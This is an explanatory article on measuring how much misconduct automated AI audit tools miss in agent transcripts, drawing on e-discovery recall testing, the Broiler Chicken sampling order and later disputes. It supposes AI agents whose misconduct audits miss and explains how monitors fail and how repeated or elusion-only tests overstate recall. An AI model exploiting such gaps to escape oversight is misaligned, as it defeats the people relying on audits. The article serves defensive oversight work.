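# Validating automated AI audit tools: lessons from recall testing in e-discovery

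## What audit tools miss, and how recall is measured

An AI audit tool is software, often itself an AI model, that searches another model, its code, or records of what it did, and flags items that may matter for safety. Recall testing estimates how much such a search missed. The method comes from information retrieval, the study of how to find documents in large collections. Lawyers in the United States have used it since the early 2010s to check machine-learning software that searches company files for evidence.

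Suppose an AI lab runs an audit tool over 1,000 transcripts, each the full record of one session in which an AI agent worked on a task. The tool reports 40 problems. Staff read those 40 transcripts and agree that 32 of them show real misconduct. Nobody has read the other 960, which could contain eight more cases or a few hundred. Someone has to read at least some of them to find out, and it isn't obvious how many to read or who should do it. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 390 AI audit tools and reports interviews with 35 practitioners, who struggled to apply consistent standards and methods. Litigators have been arguing for longer about how much to read and who should read it.

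### How lawyers search for evidence

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can send the other written requests for documents on a given subject. The side that receives a request (the producing party) must search its own files and hand over the documents that fall within it, which are called responsive. When the files are electronic, lawyers call this process e-discovery. Oard and Webber (2013) explain in *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* that the law requires a reasonable inquiry, in proportion to the money at stake, rather than a perfect one. The requesting party writes its request without seeing the files and afterwards sees only what the other side hands over. Someone outside an AI lab who reads the lab's account of its own audit is in much the same position.

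At first, lawyers read every document. Each one takes a few minutes, and one merger investigation needed 225 attorneys to get through 1.6 million. With keyword search, software picked out the documents that contained certain terms, and people read only those.

Technology-assisted review (TAR) came next, using machine learning to sort the documents. In the early form, a lawyer labels each document in a training set as responsive or not, and an algorithm learns which words and phrases separate the two groups. Training then stops, the software scores every remaining document, and those below a cut-off go into a discard pile that nobody reads.

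Continuous active learning has no separate training phase. The software presents the highest-scoring documents, a person labels them, the algorithm retrains on the new labels, and the cycle repeats until almost nothing relevant turns up. Grossman and Cormack, who developed this method, give a simple stopping rule in *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (2018), which is to quit when the non-relevant labels outnumber the relevant ones by 1,000. The process still leaves a set of discarded documents, though a better-chosen one.

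### The measures, on 1,000 transcripts

Go back to the lab, and suppose that somebody with unlimited patience reads all 1,000 transcripts and finds misconduct in 80.

| | Misconduct | No misconduct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the tool | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Discard pile | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of the whole collection that is relevant, here 80 of 1,000, or 8%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are relevant (32 of 40, or 80%). Recall is the share of relevant items that the tool flagged (32 of 80, or 40%). Elusion is the share of the discard pile that is relevant (48 of 960, or 5%).

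Elusion is easy to misread. The lab could truthfully report that 95% of the transcripts its tool passed over were clean, and the tool would still have missed more misconduct than it found. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, illustrate this with a review that finds nothing. If 1% of a collection is relevant, that review has an elusion of 1%, which sounds excellent. Multiplying elusion by the size of the discard pile makes it useful, because it gives the number of missed items, which can be compared with the number found.

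In practice, no lab reads all 1,000 transcripts, but it can run an elusion test by reading a random sample from the discard pile. Suppose staff read 200 of the 960 discarded transcripts and find 10 cases. The best estimate of elusion is 5%, but another 200 transcripts might have contained 6 cases or 15. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in at least 95 of every 100 repeated samples. For 10 cases in 200, the standard binomial calculation gives about 2.4% to 9%, or between 23 and 86 missed transcripts. This puts recall between 27% and 58%, a wide range given that staff had to read 200 transcripts to get it.

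Recall is harder to estimate when relevant items are rare, as we hope serious misconduct is. Grossman and Cormack consider a sample of 1,600 discarded documents that contains no relevant ones. With 95% confidence, at most 0.23% of the discard pile is relevant, but in a pile of a million documents that could still be 2,300. If the search had found 1,000 relevant documents, its recall could be anywhere from 30% to 100%. Many lawyers ask for a sample of about 2,400 because it guarantees a margin of error of no more than two percentage points. But that margin is a share of the whole pile, so if only 2% of the pile is relevant, the guaranteed margin is as large as the percentage they are trying to measure.

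All of these figures also depend on a person's judgment of what counts as misconduct, or as responsive. That judgment is the reference label, which lawyers often call the "gold standard", and it is less reliable than that name suggests. Two equally competent teams of reviewers will agree on no more than about 70% of the documents that either marks as responsive. In the 1950s, two groups compared rival retrieval systems on the same 15,000 documents, and the evaluation failed because they agreed only 30.9% of the time, even after talks to reconcile their judgments.

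A careful human reviewer scored against another careful human reviewer will get a recall of roughly 70%. Lawyers have turned this into an informal rule that 70% is a passing score. Grossman and Cormack reject the rule because recall depends on who set the labels. If the labels come from the review being tested, recall is 100% by construction. A lab that used one AI model both to flag transcripts and to set the reference labels would have nearly the same problem.

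### Why precision is no guide to recall

In the table, 32 of the tool's 40 flags were right. If the discard pile had held 8 missed cases instead of 48, recall would have been 80%. If it had held 288, recall would have been 10%. Precision is 80% either way, because its calculation doesn't include the discard pile. This is obvious on paper, but much less so to someone who sees a search system return one good result after another.

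The classic demonstration is Blair and Maron's *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (1985). They tested STAIRS, IBM's full-text search program, on just under 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages) from a lawsuit over the construction of the San Francisco area's rapid transit system. The two lead defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew the case turned these into queries and sent back the results, and the lawyers could ask for further searches as often as they liked. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied, meaning the lawyer believed it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

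The researchers then looked for relevant documents that the searches had missed. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents in the database were relevant, so a random sample of the whole database would have contained too few of them to be useful. Instead, they sampled from parts of the unretrieved material that seemed likely to be rich in relevant documents, and gave the samples to the lawyers without saying where they came from. Over the 40 requests they scored, precision averaged 79% and recall averaged 20%. The 20% is a maximum, since relevant documents outside the sampled parts went uncounted. On one request, recall was 2.8% even though every document the paralegals retrieved was relevant.

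The searches missed documents because the searchers had to guess the words other people had used, not because they were careless, and nothing in the results showed what was missing. For one request, they searched for "accident" along with the relevant names. People who wrote critically about the event called it an accident, but those who were involved, and perhaps to blame, called it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting opened with a remark that everyone knew why they were there. The search was therefore weakest on some of the documents a lawyer would most want to see.

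Blair (1996), in *STAIRS Redux*, attributes the lawyers' confidence to what Don Swanson, an early researcher in the field, had called the "fallacy of abundance". Finding something relevant in a large collection is easy, and it feels like success. Blair also warns that an evaluator who looks half-heartedly for missed documents will find few of them and therefore report high recall.

The STAIRS study is old and tested only one system. Gerard Salton, another pioneer of the field, objected that recall this low was typical of working retrieval systems and even represented good performance. That may have been a fair defense of STAIRS, but it does not reassure anyone who relies on such a system. Later tests mostly support Salton's claim about what is typical. Grossman and Cormack cite average recall for keyword searches of 22% in a 2007 evaluation and 24% in 2008. The same series reported 57% in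 2006, but Oard and Webber say that the assessors judged only very highly ranked documents that year, so Blair's warning probably applies. In a separate experiment from 2009, most people thought they had found 51–60% of the relevant documents when average recall was 7%.

An AI model that reads whole transcripts doesn't depend on exact words the way STAIRS did, so the 20% figure doesn't predict how well such a tool will do, and it may do far better. But its users will still see only the flagged items, which will look convincing whether the tool found most of the misconduct or a tenth of it.

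### Losses multiply across stages

Most searches have several stages, and each one loses some relevant documents. A legal team might filter by keyword, then run TAR on what remains, then have people read what TAR selects. If each stage keeps 70% of the relevant documents that reach it, the whole process keeps 70% × 70% × 70%, or about 34%. Grossman and Cormack call this end-to-end recall. If each stage keeps 85%, the total is still only 61%. Without the keyword filter, it rises to 72%, which is why they advise against filtering by keyword before TAR where cost allows.

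Multiplying the recall rates of each stage gives the exact overall recall only if each rate is measured on the relevant documents that survived the earlier stages. If an evaluator tests three stages separately on the full collection and finds 70% recall for each, overall recall could be anywhere from 10%, if the stages all miss different documents, to 70%, if they all miss the same ones. Finding the actual figure requires measuring the whole process.

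People often quote the recall of one stage as if it covered the whole process. In a 2013 case about hip implants, *In re Biomet*, the court concluded that the process had missed "a comparatively modest number of documents". The keyword stage alone had an estimated recall of about 60%, so the recall of the whole process must have been lower.

An AI audit works in much the same way. A lab logs some sessions and not others, a tool flags some of the logged ones, and a person dismisses some of the flags as false alarms. A vendor's claim that its tool has 85% recall covers only the second step. The audit also misses misconduct in unlogged sessions and in flagged transcripts that a reviewer wrongly dismissed, but those misses don't count against the tool.

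### Testing a tool and validating one use of it

A search tool's user might want to know both whether it generally works and whether it worked this time. "Neither is a substitute for the other", write Grossman and Cormack, who compare this to surgery. A patient wants a procedure with a good record on similar patients, and also wants tests afterwards to show that this operation succeeded.

To answer the first question, researchers use a benchmark, a shared collection with reference labels that anyone can test a tool on. The best known in e-discovery is the Legal Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology co-sponsors. It ran from 2006 to 2011, first on seven million documents from the tobacco lawsuits and later on emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. In its main exercise, teams received a mock legal complaint and mock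 document requests and had to find all the responsive documents. Volunteer reviewers labelled a sample, teams could appeal labels they thought were wrong, and a senior lawyer decided the appeals.

The results varied widely, even though all the teams were attempting roughly the same job with some form of TAR. In 2008, one company, H5, reached 62% recall at 81% precision, and none of the other three teams got above 16% recall. In 2009, eleven teams carried out 24 reviews. TREC scored them by F1, an average of recall and precision that is high only if both are high. Nine reviews scored between 58% and 84%, and the other 15 between 2% and 43%.

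In 2011, Grossman and Cormack used the 2009 data to compare TAR with people. The volunteers' manual review averaged 59% recall and 32% precision, while the TAR reviews averaged 77% recall and 85% precision. Courts in several countries later cited this work when they approved TAR. There are reasons to read it narrowly. Only the difference in precision was statistically significant. The study compared the most consistently effective TAR reviews with ordinary manual review. Cormack had led one of the winning teams, and the pair later registered "Continuous Active Learning" as a trademark. The recall figures may also be somewhat too high for all the reviews because, as Oard and Webber point out, no team had a reason to appeal when the volunteers wrongly rejected a document that no team had retrieved.

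The study supports the claim that some TAR methods can match or beat manual review, but not that TAR works in general. Most of the methods at TREC did worse than manual review. According to Grossman and Cormack, many vendors nonetheless relabelled their existing products as TAR and cited TREC as proof that they worked. A good benchmark score for one AI audit tool would be equally poor evidence that another tool works, even if both run on similar models.

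A method that scores well in one setting can also do poorly in another. Before Blair and Maron's study, two well-regarded experiments had found that full-text search worked well, but they used fewer than 760 documents. In Blair and Maron's collection of 40,000 documents, a single search term could return over 10,000, so the searchers added terms to shorten the list, and each added term excluded relevant documents.

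Each use of a tool therefore needs its own validation on the collection it searched. This validation is usually smaller than a benchmark, because one lawsuit's budget can't cover weeks of labelling. Grossman and Cormack propose a stratified sample, which means separate random samples from the documents that reviewers marked responsive, those they rejected, and those the software discarded. A reviewer then assesses the samples, shuffled together, without knowing which group each document came from, much as in the test that a court ordered in the Broiler Chicken antitrust case. Weighting the results by the size of each group gives an estimate of end-to-end recall.

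They also want someone to read the missed documents, not just count them. Perhaps 70% or more of the responsive documents in a typical case are similar to one another and only marginally important, so a review can reach a respectable recall by finding only those while missing a small, different group that matters far more.

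## The blind sampling test ordered in the Broiler Chicken case

Grossman had already written a test along these lines into a court order. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois issued it on 3 January 2018 in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), a group of lawsuits in which buyers accused chicken producers of conspiring to raise prices. According to Bauer (2018) in the *Richmond Journal of Law and Technology*, Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Gilbert expected a fight over a great many documents and brought in Grossman as special master, an outsider who handles part of a case for the court. Her order gives sample sizes, a formula and a way to settle disputes, so it is specific enough to copy.

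### What each side disclosed beforehand

Much of the order covers the search itself. By 19 January 2018, a producing party that chose TAR had to name its software and vendor. It also had to describe in general terms how it would train the algorithm, which kinds of documents it would leave out, and what quality checks it would run. The requesting party then had seven days to raise concerns or suggest training examples. The producing party could refuse the examples, subject to a ruling by Grossman or the court.

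Parties that used keywords had more to disclose, including the words their software ignored and how it handled misspellings. They proposed search terms, with known synonyms and common spellings, and the other side had 12 days to propose changes. A party that objected to a change had to support its objection, for example by estimating how many irrelevant documents the new term would bring in. The requesting side could ask for more terms once, in May 2018, by which time it should have received some documents and learned how the people in them wrote. This partly addresses the problem in Blair and Maron's study, where searchers had to guess the words other people had used.

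Each party had to disclose any extra filters it applied and any files it still couldn't open when discovery ended. The parties didn't have to disclose legal strategy, and the list of required TAR disclosures doesn't include the training documents or the lawyers' labels on them. The requesting party could learn roughly how the search would work from these disclosures, but not whether it had succeeded.

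### Three piles and one blind reader

The test starts once the producing party reasonably believes it has found substantially all the responsive documents. The party divides its collection into three subcollections. The first holds the documents that its review identified as responsive, the second those that a person read and rejected, and the third those that TAR excluded and nobody read. In an AI audit, the equivalents would be transcripts in which staff confirmed a problem, those that staff read and dismissed, and those that the tool never passed on to them.

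The producing party draws 500 documents at random from the first pile, 500 from the second and 2,000 from the third. It mixes the 3,000 together, removes any sign of which pile each came from or how anyone had labelled it, and gives them to a subject matter expert, an attorney who knows the case. The expert labels each one responsive or not. The producing party can ask for smaller samples if these would be unduly burdensome.

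Reviewers sometimes mark irrelevant documents as responsive, so the sample of documents they marked responsive is used to correct the count of what they found. The sample of documents they marked non-responsive is used to estimate how many responsive ones they wrongly rejected, and the sample of documents the software excluded is used to estimate how many it missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that labels from the retrieved documents alone put no useful limit on the number missed by the software.

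The labelling is blind because people tend to confirm what they already know. In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, Grossman and Cormack (2021) compare reviewers who know the earlier labels to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. Investigators found that Hans was picking up cues from the questioner and failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Grossman and Cormack write that nobody can bound the resulting error if reviewers know or can guess a document's earlier label.

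The expert works for the producing party and may have taken part in the original review. The order's blinding keeps the expert from favouring one pile over another, but it can't stop him or her from reading the requests narrowly throughout. A narrow reading would probably raise the recall estimate, since borderline documents are more likely than clearly responsive ones to be in the two rejected piles.

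The requesting party can partly check the expert's labels. It receives a table of all 3,000 documents showing which pile each came from, how the expert labelled it, and whether it is privileged (legally protected from disclosure). It also receives the recall estimate and a copy of every responsive, non-privileged document in the sample that it didn't already have. It can therefore look up documents from the first pile that the expert called non-responsive and judge whether the expert was too strict. It can't do this for the other two piles, because it never sees the documents the expert rejected there.

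The two sides then meet to discuss whether the review is substantially complete. If the rejected piles still seem to hold a substantial number of responsive documents that are neither marginal nor duplicates, the review continues and the parties repeat the test "as warranted". If they can't agree, the special master decides, and either side can ask the court to review her decision.

### The formula, with numbers

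Appendix A of the order scales up each sample to the size of its pile:

- Responsive documents found ≈ size of pile 1 × responsive documents in its sample ÷ 500
- Responsive documents wrongly rejected ≈ size of pile 2 × responsive documents in its sample ÷ 500
- Responsive documents never read ≈ size of pile 3 × responsive documents in its sample ÷ 2,000
- Recall ≈ found ÷ (found + wrongly rejected + never read)

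Suppose a company has a million documents, divided as follows. The last column gives the standard error, which is how much each estimate would typically vary from one random sample to another.

| Pile | Size | Sample | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive in pile | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found responsive | 100,000 | 500 | 450 | 90,000 | 1,340 |
| Read and rejected | 200,000 | 500 | 25 | 10,000 | 1,950 |
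| Never read | 700,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 14,000 | 2,190 |

Estimated recall is 90,000 ÷ 114,000, or 79%. Pooling the samples without scaling them would give 450 ÷ 515, or 87%. That is too high because each responsive document in the first sample represents 200 documents, while each one in the second represents 400 and each one in the third represents 350.

The order doesn't ask for a confidence interval, but the table contains enough to calculate one. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, sets out the usual method. For a pile of size N, where a share p of a sample of n documents is responsive, the standard error of the estimated count is N × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). For the third pile, that is 700,000 × √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 2,000), or about 2,190. (A small correction for sampling without replacement makes almost no difference here.)

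Both rejected piles contribute to the count of missed documents. Their errors are independent, so they combine as √(1,950² + 2,190²), or about 2,930. The standard error of recall is then:

√[(missed × error in found)² + (found × error in missed)²] ÷ (found + missed)²

With these numbers, the standard error is √[(24,000 × 1,340)² + (90,000 × 2,930)²] ÷ 114,000², or about 0.020. Under a normal distribution, 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, which gives a margin of 4 percentage points and an interval of roughly 75% to 83%.

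Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the second term, the count of missed documents. Reading more of the documents already found would hardly narrow the interval, so it makes sense to draw two-thirds of the sample from the never-read pile. An even split of 1,000 documents per pile would have widened the margin to about 4.6 points. The read-and-rejected pile also matters, despite its small sample, because it holds 10,000 of the 24,000 missed documents in this example. A party that sampled only the never-read pile, as some later wanted to do in the Uber and Insulin Pricing cases, would overlook all 10,000.

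The calculation works reasonably well here because the samples contain 25 and 40 missed documents. With only a few, it can be badly off. Webber gives an example in which a search retrieves 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, for a recall of 25%, and an evaluator samples 100 retrieved documents and 100 of the 100,000 unretrieved ones. Over many repetitions the recall estimates average 31%, and a sample with no missed documents gives an estimate of exactly 100%. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own work therefore benefit from taking small samples. He recommends instead simulating many possible counts of relevant documents in each pile, all consistent with the samples, and taking the interval from the spread of the resulting recalls.

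Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a more cautious method, which gives a guaranteed minimum for recall. It uses exact probabilities to calculate the lowest plausible number found and the highest plausible number missed, then works out recall from those two bounds. They describe it for two piles. Extending it to three, and splitting the 5% allowance for error evenly among them, gives a minimum of about 72% for this example, compared with a best estimate of about 79% from the same 3,000 labels.

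### What a score of 70% to 80% means

Appendix A describes a recall estimate of around 70% to 80% as "consistent with, but not the sole indicator of," an adequate review. Even a thorough search can have recall in this range because reviewers often disagree about what is responsive. Grossman and Cormack estimate that even the majority vote of three experts might get only about 75% recall against another expert's labels. So 80% is a strong result when the reference labels are blind and independent, and a claim of 98% should probably prompt questions about who did the labelling.

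The range also applies to software and human reviewers together, so Grossman and Cormack think the software alone may need 85% to 95%.

Grossman declined to treat the range as a pass mark. A review may be adequate with a score somewhat below it, or inadequate with a score above it. Adequacy also depends on how many documents the review missed and what is in them, which the order calls their "novelty and materiality".

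The samples in the worked example contain 65 missed documents. If all 65 are copies of a weekly price bulletin that the other side already has, the misses do little harm. But if three of the 40 from the never-read pile are emails in which executives at rival companies discuss cutting production, an estimated 1,000 more like them remain unread (the 95% interval runs from about 200 to 3,000). Recall is 79% in both cases, but no sensible special master would call the second review complete.

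Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in contrast, object in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* that recall treats all relevant items as equally valuable. They tested rules that stop a medical literature search once the answer seems clear. Under one rule, searches found only 31% of the relevant studies on average, but for 97% of 135 questions they led to the same conclusion as the full evidence about whether a diagnostic test's false-positive rate was below 10%. This works because many medical studies measure the same thing. Evidence of a conspiracy, however, may be in a handful of documents that resemble nothing else in the collection, and the same is probably true of evidence of serious misconduct by an AI agent.

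### Manual review, and documents outside the collection

The test applies whether or not a party uses technology-assisted review (TAR). If people review every document, there are no unreviewed documents to sample, so the party samples 500 documents marked responsive and 2,500 marked non-responsive. Bauer regards the inclusion of manual review as the order's most unusual feature. Courts had generally accepted a lawyer's word that a manual review was reasonable unless the other side could show a deficiency, but they wanted statistics from anyone who used an algorithm.

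Bauer argues that equal treatment favours TAR in practice. In Grossman and Cormack's 2011 study, recall for human reviewers ranged from 25% to 80% across five topics, against 67% to 87% for TAR. After a failed test, manual reviewers also have to go back over their documents one by one, whereas a TAR team can correct some labels and rerun the software. This is a reason to expect more manual reviews to fail, but a weak argument against testing them. Tredennick and Pickens thought the method could work in other cases, including those with plain manual review. At least one later validation order, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia in *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* (2020), opens in much the same words as the Broiler Chicken order.

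A larger gap is that the order treats the collection as complete. It defines the collection as the documents that remain after keywords and other filters, so a responsive email that the keywords missed isn't in any of the three piles. If a keyword filter had kept 70% of the responsive documents in the worked example, recall for the whole process would be about 55%, but the test result would still be 79%.

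The earlier parts of the order reduce this risk, since the parties negotiate their search terms and the requesting side can ask for the email of a limited number of people to go into TAR without keyword filtering. But nobody measures what the keywords removed. A party could fix this by adding a fourth pile for the documents the filters removed, although the sample from that pile would probably need to be large because responsive documents are likely to be sparse there.

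### Quoted margins of error

Grossman and Cormack complain that vendors and commentators exaggerate what samples can show. They write that a promised margin of ±2% means only that someone drew a random sample of about 2,400 documents, and that ±5% means a sample of 385. The margin of error on recall is several times larger.

In the worked example, 11.4% of the million documents are responsive, so a single random sample of 385 from the whole collection would contain about 44 responsive documents. Recall can be estimated only from those 44, so its margin is about 12 points instead of 5. With a sample of 2,400, the margin is about 5 points instead of 2. If only 1% of the collection were responsive, a sample of 2,400 would contain about 24 responsive documents, and the margin would be 16 points.

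The Broiler Chicken order mostly avoids this problem. It gives its sample sizes as plain numbers, and sampling each group of documents separately makes better use of those samples. But it requires only a single recall estimate, with no confidence interval, so a party can report 79% without disclosing that 75% is also plausible. The parties could calculate the interval from the existing labels without reviewing more documents.

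Grossman and Cormack also argue, more fundamentally, that researchers devised recall to compare search methods, and that nobody can feasibly measure it precisely in a single case. Even with a precise figure, they say, a court wouldn't know whether more searching would be worth the expense. They would rather have parties show that they followed a method supported by published evidence. This position is somewhat inconsistent with Grossman's own order from three years earlier. But they accept that a sample can reveal a major failure even though it can't guarantee success, which is close to how the order uses sampling.

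Schieneman and Gricks (2013), in *The Implications of Rule 26(g) on the Use of Technology-Assisted Review*, argued that parties should measure the outcome of their own reviews. When Grossman and Cormack criticised that article, the e-discovery researcher Herbert Roitblat replied that how you cook a turkey in the laboratory may not be a good guide to how it tastes from your own kitchen. Roitblat's argument looks stronger for a new kind of tool with little published evidence behind it, because a rough measurement of the search at hand is more useful than a precise measurement of a different one.

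### Testing until the review passes

The order lets the parties repeat the test after a poor result, which seems only fair to a producing party that has gone back and done more work. It also creates a statistical problem, which Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, analyse in detail. (A one-phase review is one in which the software keeps learning until the end, as in continuous active learning.)

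In a simple case, every document in a large collection is relevant and the target is 50% recall. Before the review starts, someone draws a random sample of 10 documents. The team then reviews the collection in some order and stops when it has found five of the 10, because estimated recall has just reached 50%. On average, 10 random documents divide the review order into 11 equal gaps, so the fifth appears 5/11 of the way through and average recall is about 45%. With a sample of 100, the average rises to 49.5%, still short of the target. The shortfall occurs because the team checks repeatedly and stops the first time the estimate reaches 50%, which sometimes happens early by luck.

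Lewis and colleagues find the same bias in a common practice that is closer to the Broiler Chicken procedure. A team reviews documents until the review seems finished, then samples the unread ones. If the sample looks bad, the team uses it as training data, reviews some more and samples again. The process is more likely to end on a sample that, by chance, makes the review look better than it is.

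Suppose a review's true recall is 68%, the standard error is 2 points, and both sides informally treat 70% as a pass. The review will pass a single test about 16% of the time. If the producing party can take up to four tests, each with a new sample, and the extra work between tests doesn't raise recall, the chance of at least one pass is about 50%. Any passing test will report recall of 70% or more, which is higher than the true 68%.

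The order sets no limit on the number of rounds and makes no adjustment for them, yet a figure of 71% reported on its own from the fourth round is weaker evidence than the same figure from the first. The problem is reduced, but not removed, because the order has no fixed pass mark to reach by luck, further review usually does find more documents, and someone reads what each sample turned up. The parties should at least report every round.

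Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that once a team has used the labels from a failed sample to improve its search, it can no longer use them to certify the improved version. For the next round, the team needs either fresh labels or a sequential method fixed in advance. Such a method can divide the allowed error among the rounds, so a party that wants 95% confidence overall and plans for two rounds would test each at 97.5%.

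Lewis and colleagues offer a rule that avoids repeated tests. Before the review, someone labels randomly chosen documents until the sample contains a set number of relevant ones. The review stops when it has reached enough of these to show, with 95% confidence, that it has met its recall target. The number needed is fixed in advance, so the team can check its progress as often as it likes. For a target of 80%, a sample with 14 relevant documents requires the review to reach all 14, because a review with recall below 80% would do so less than 5% of the time (0.8^14 = 0.044). With 158 relevant documents, it has to reach 135.

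The rule requires a lot of labelling when relevant documents are rare. In one of their test categories, only 0.24% of the documents were relevant, so finding each relevant document for the sample meant labelling about 410 irrelevant ones. Validating tools that search agent transcripts for rare misconduct is difficult for the same reason. The rule also counts a document as found once someone has reviewed it, even if that person wrongly rejected it, so it would miss the errors that the second Broiler Chicken sample can catch. For a finished review, Lewis and colleagues point to a multi-stage test by William Dimm, which plans for several rounds of sampling from the start and has shown promise in reducing the work needed to decide whether to accept the result.

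## The Uber and Insulin Pricing disputes over sampling only discarded documents

The Broiler Chicken test takes samples from three piles. Many producing parties would rather sample only the discard pile, the documents that nobody read. This is a little cheaper, and it can make a poor review look good. Judges considered this practice in lawsuits against Uber in 2024 and in a case about insulin prices in 2025.

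### One review, two recall figures

To estimate recall from an elusion test alone, a party treats everything its reviewers marked responsive as correctly found, and the only misses it counts are those it estimates are in the discard pile:

Recall ≈ marked responsive ÷ (marked responsive + estimated responsive in the discard pile)

This formula leaves out the documents that people read and rejected. That is safe only if the reviewers correctly labelled nearly everything they read.

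Douglas Forrest, a consultant who advises plaintiffs in large lawsuits, uses a hypothetical collection of 5 million documents to show what can go wrong. His example appears in *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, a professional association for e-discovery specialists, and uses the same sample sizes as Broiler Chicken.

| Pile | Size | Sample | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive in pile |
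|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Read and rejected | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |
| Total | 5,000,000 | 3,000 | 690 | 605,000 |

(The article's own table misprints the last total as 530,000.)

Estimated recall is 76% (250,000 ÷ 330,000) using the elusion sample alone and 37% (225,000 ÷ 605,000) using all three samples. Nearly all of the difference comes from documents that reviewers read and wrongly rejected. Correcting only for the documents they wrongly accepted would lower the estimate to 74%.

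A larger elusion sample would narrow the 95% interval around the 76% figure but wouldn't correct the figure. With 2,000 documents, the interval runs from about 70% to 81%.

In Forrest's dramatic example, reviewers rejected 300,000 of the 525,000 responsive documents they read, which is more than half. But if only 5% of the rejected pile were responsive, instead of 40%, recall would be 66% and the elusion test would still give 76%.

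Reviewers can make many such mistakes for ordinary reasons. Forrest mentions changes to their instructions, staff turnover, and new documents that don't resemble the earlier ones. In continuous active learning, the algorithm also trains on these mistakes. If reviewers wrongly reject a few emails of some kind, the software learns to rank similar emails low, and nobody may ever read them. An elusion sample might include some of them, but the person reading it has to recognise them as responsive, and that person is often one of the reviewers who rejected the first few.

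### The Irish insurance study

One direct comparison of the two tests comes from a real lawsuit over the accounts of a failed Irish insurance company. In *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024) used 169,000 documents and grouped the other side's 55 requests into ten topics. Pairs of barristers reviewed each topic twice, once with Grossman and Cormack's continuous active learning tool and once with a leading commercial tool. They were to stop when fewer than 5% of the documents were relevant in three consecutive batches of 200.

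An independent reviewer then labelled a stratified sample without knowing the earlier labels. For the commercial tool, the researchers also ran the elusion test that its provider recommended. The original barristers read the elusion sample first, and an independent reader then read the same documents. Six topics have recall estimates from both kinds of test:

| Topic | Blind stratified sample | Elusion test, original reviewers | Elusion test, independent reader |
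|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 69% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 24% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 42% | 67% | 93% |
| 9 | 55% | 91% | 40% |

The original reviewers' elusion tests gave higher recall estimates than the blind samples on five topics, by 16 to 36 percentage points. On topic 4, their estimate was 14 points lower. The estimates averaged about 70% for the elusion tests and 52% for the blind samples.

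The last column shows an almost equally serious problem, which is that the estimates depend heavily on who reads the sample. Changing the reader moved the estimate for topic 9 from 91% to 40% and for topic 7 from 67% to 93%. Each relevant document in an elusion sample stands for many unread ones, so a few changed labels can change the estimate substantially. The independent reader's average was still 69%, probably because that person also read only discarded documents.

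O'Halloran and colleagues also suspect bias, because reviewers of an elusion sample usually know that it comes from discarded documents that are supposed to contain nothing relevant, and that the job is nearly over if they find nothing. The researchers want lawyers to abandon the elusion test.

The team wasn't neutral. Three members worked at Grant Thornton Ireland, an accounting and advisory firm, and wanted to convince the court that their tool was no worse than the commercial tool the other side was using. The other two were Grossman and Cormack, who had developed the tool that performed better. The team thanks Maples Group, a law firm, for its support. The team published elusion results only for the commercial tool, which it doesn't name but Forrest identifies as Relativity's.

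The case settled before the team could finish, so four topics have no blind estimate for either tool. The paper also gives no confidence intervals, and its printed recall formula adds up the relevant documents in the samples without scaling each sample to the size of its pile. The researchers say they followed the Broiler Chicken method, which includes that scaling, but if they skipped that step, the blind figures could be quite inaccurate.

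### A perfect score on the opioid documents

In June 2026 people with quite different interests reported a gap in the same direction. Redgrave LLP, an American law firm, compared two products made by Relativity. In one, people read and label the documents that an active learning algorithm selects. The other, aiR for Review, uses generative AI (the kind of model behind chatbots) to judge whether each document is responsive. Robert Keeling, the study's lead author, promoted the results on Relativity's blog in a post titled *Results Are In*, which calls the study independent and doesn't say who paid for it.

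Both workflows searched the same 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. A document was responsive only if it showed whether someone had followed, broken or recklessly ignored the federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances, so a mention of opioid sales wasn't enough. The active learning review took 24 people 1,123 hours, while the generative AI workflow took 18 hours of attorney time.

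When the active learning team sampled its discard pile, it found nothing responsive, so the software reported 100% recall. An expert then labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection without seeing the AI's assessments. He marked 73 as responsive. The active learning review had found 64% of them, and the generative AI tool had flagged 88%.

With only 73 responsive documents, the 64% has a margin of error of about 11 points, which is far too small to explain the gap between 64% and 100%. The review had missed about 26 of the 73, which suggests that it missed roughly 1,200 documents in the full collection. Forrest quotes the Redgrave explanation that reviewers had read responsive documents and wrongly rejected them, so those documents were never in the discard pile.

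Keeling also gives an elusion rate of 3% for this review, although the sample of discarded documents contained no responsive ones. The figures differ because his covers everything the workflow treated as non-responsive, including documents that people read and rejected. An elusion test on that larger set would probably have exposed the problem. Anyone who quotes an elusion rate should therefore say which documents it covers.

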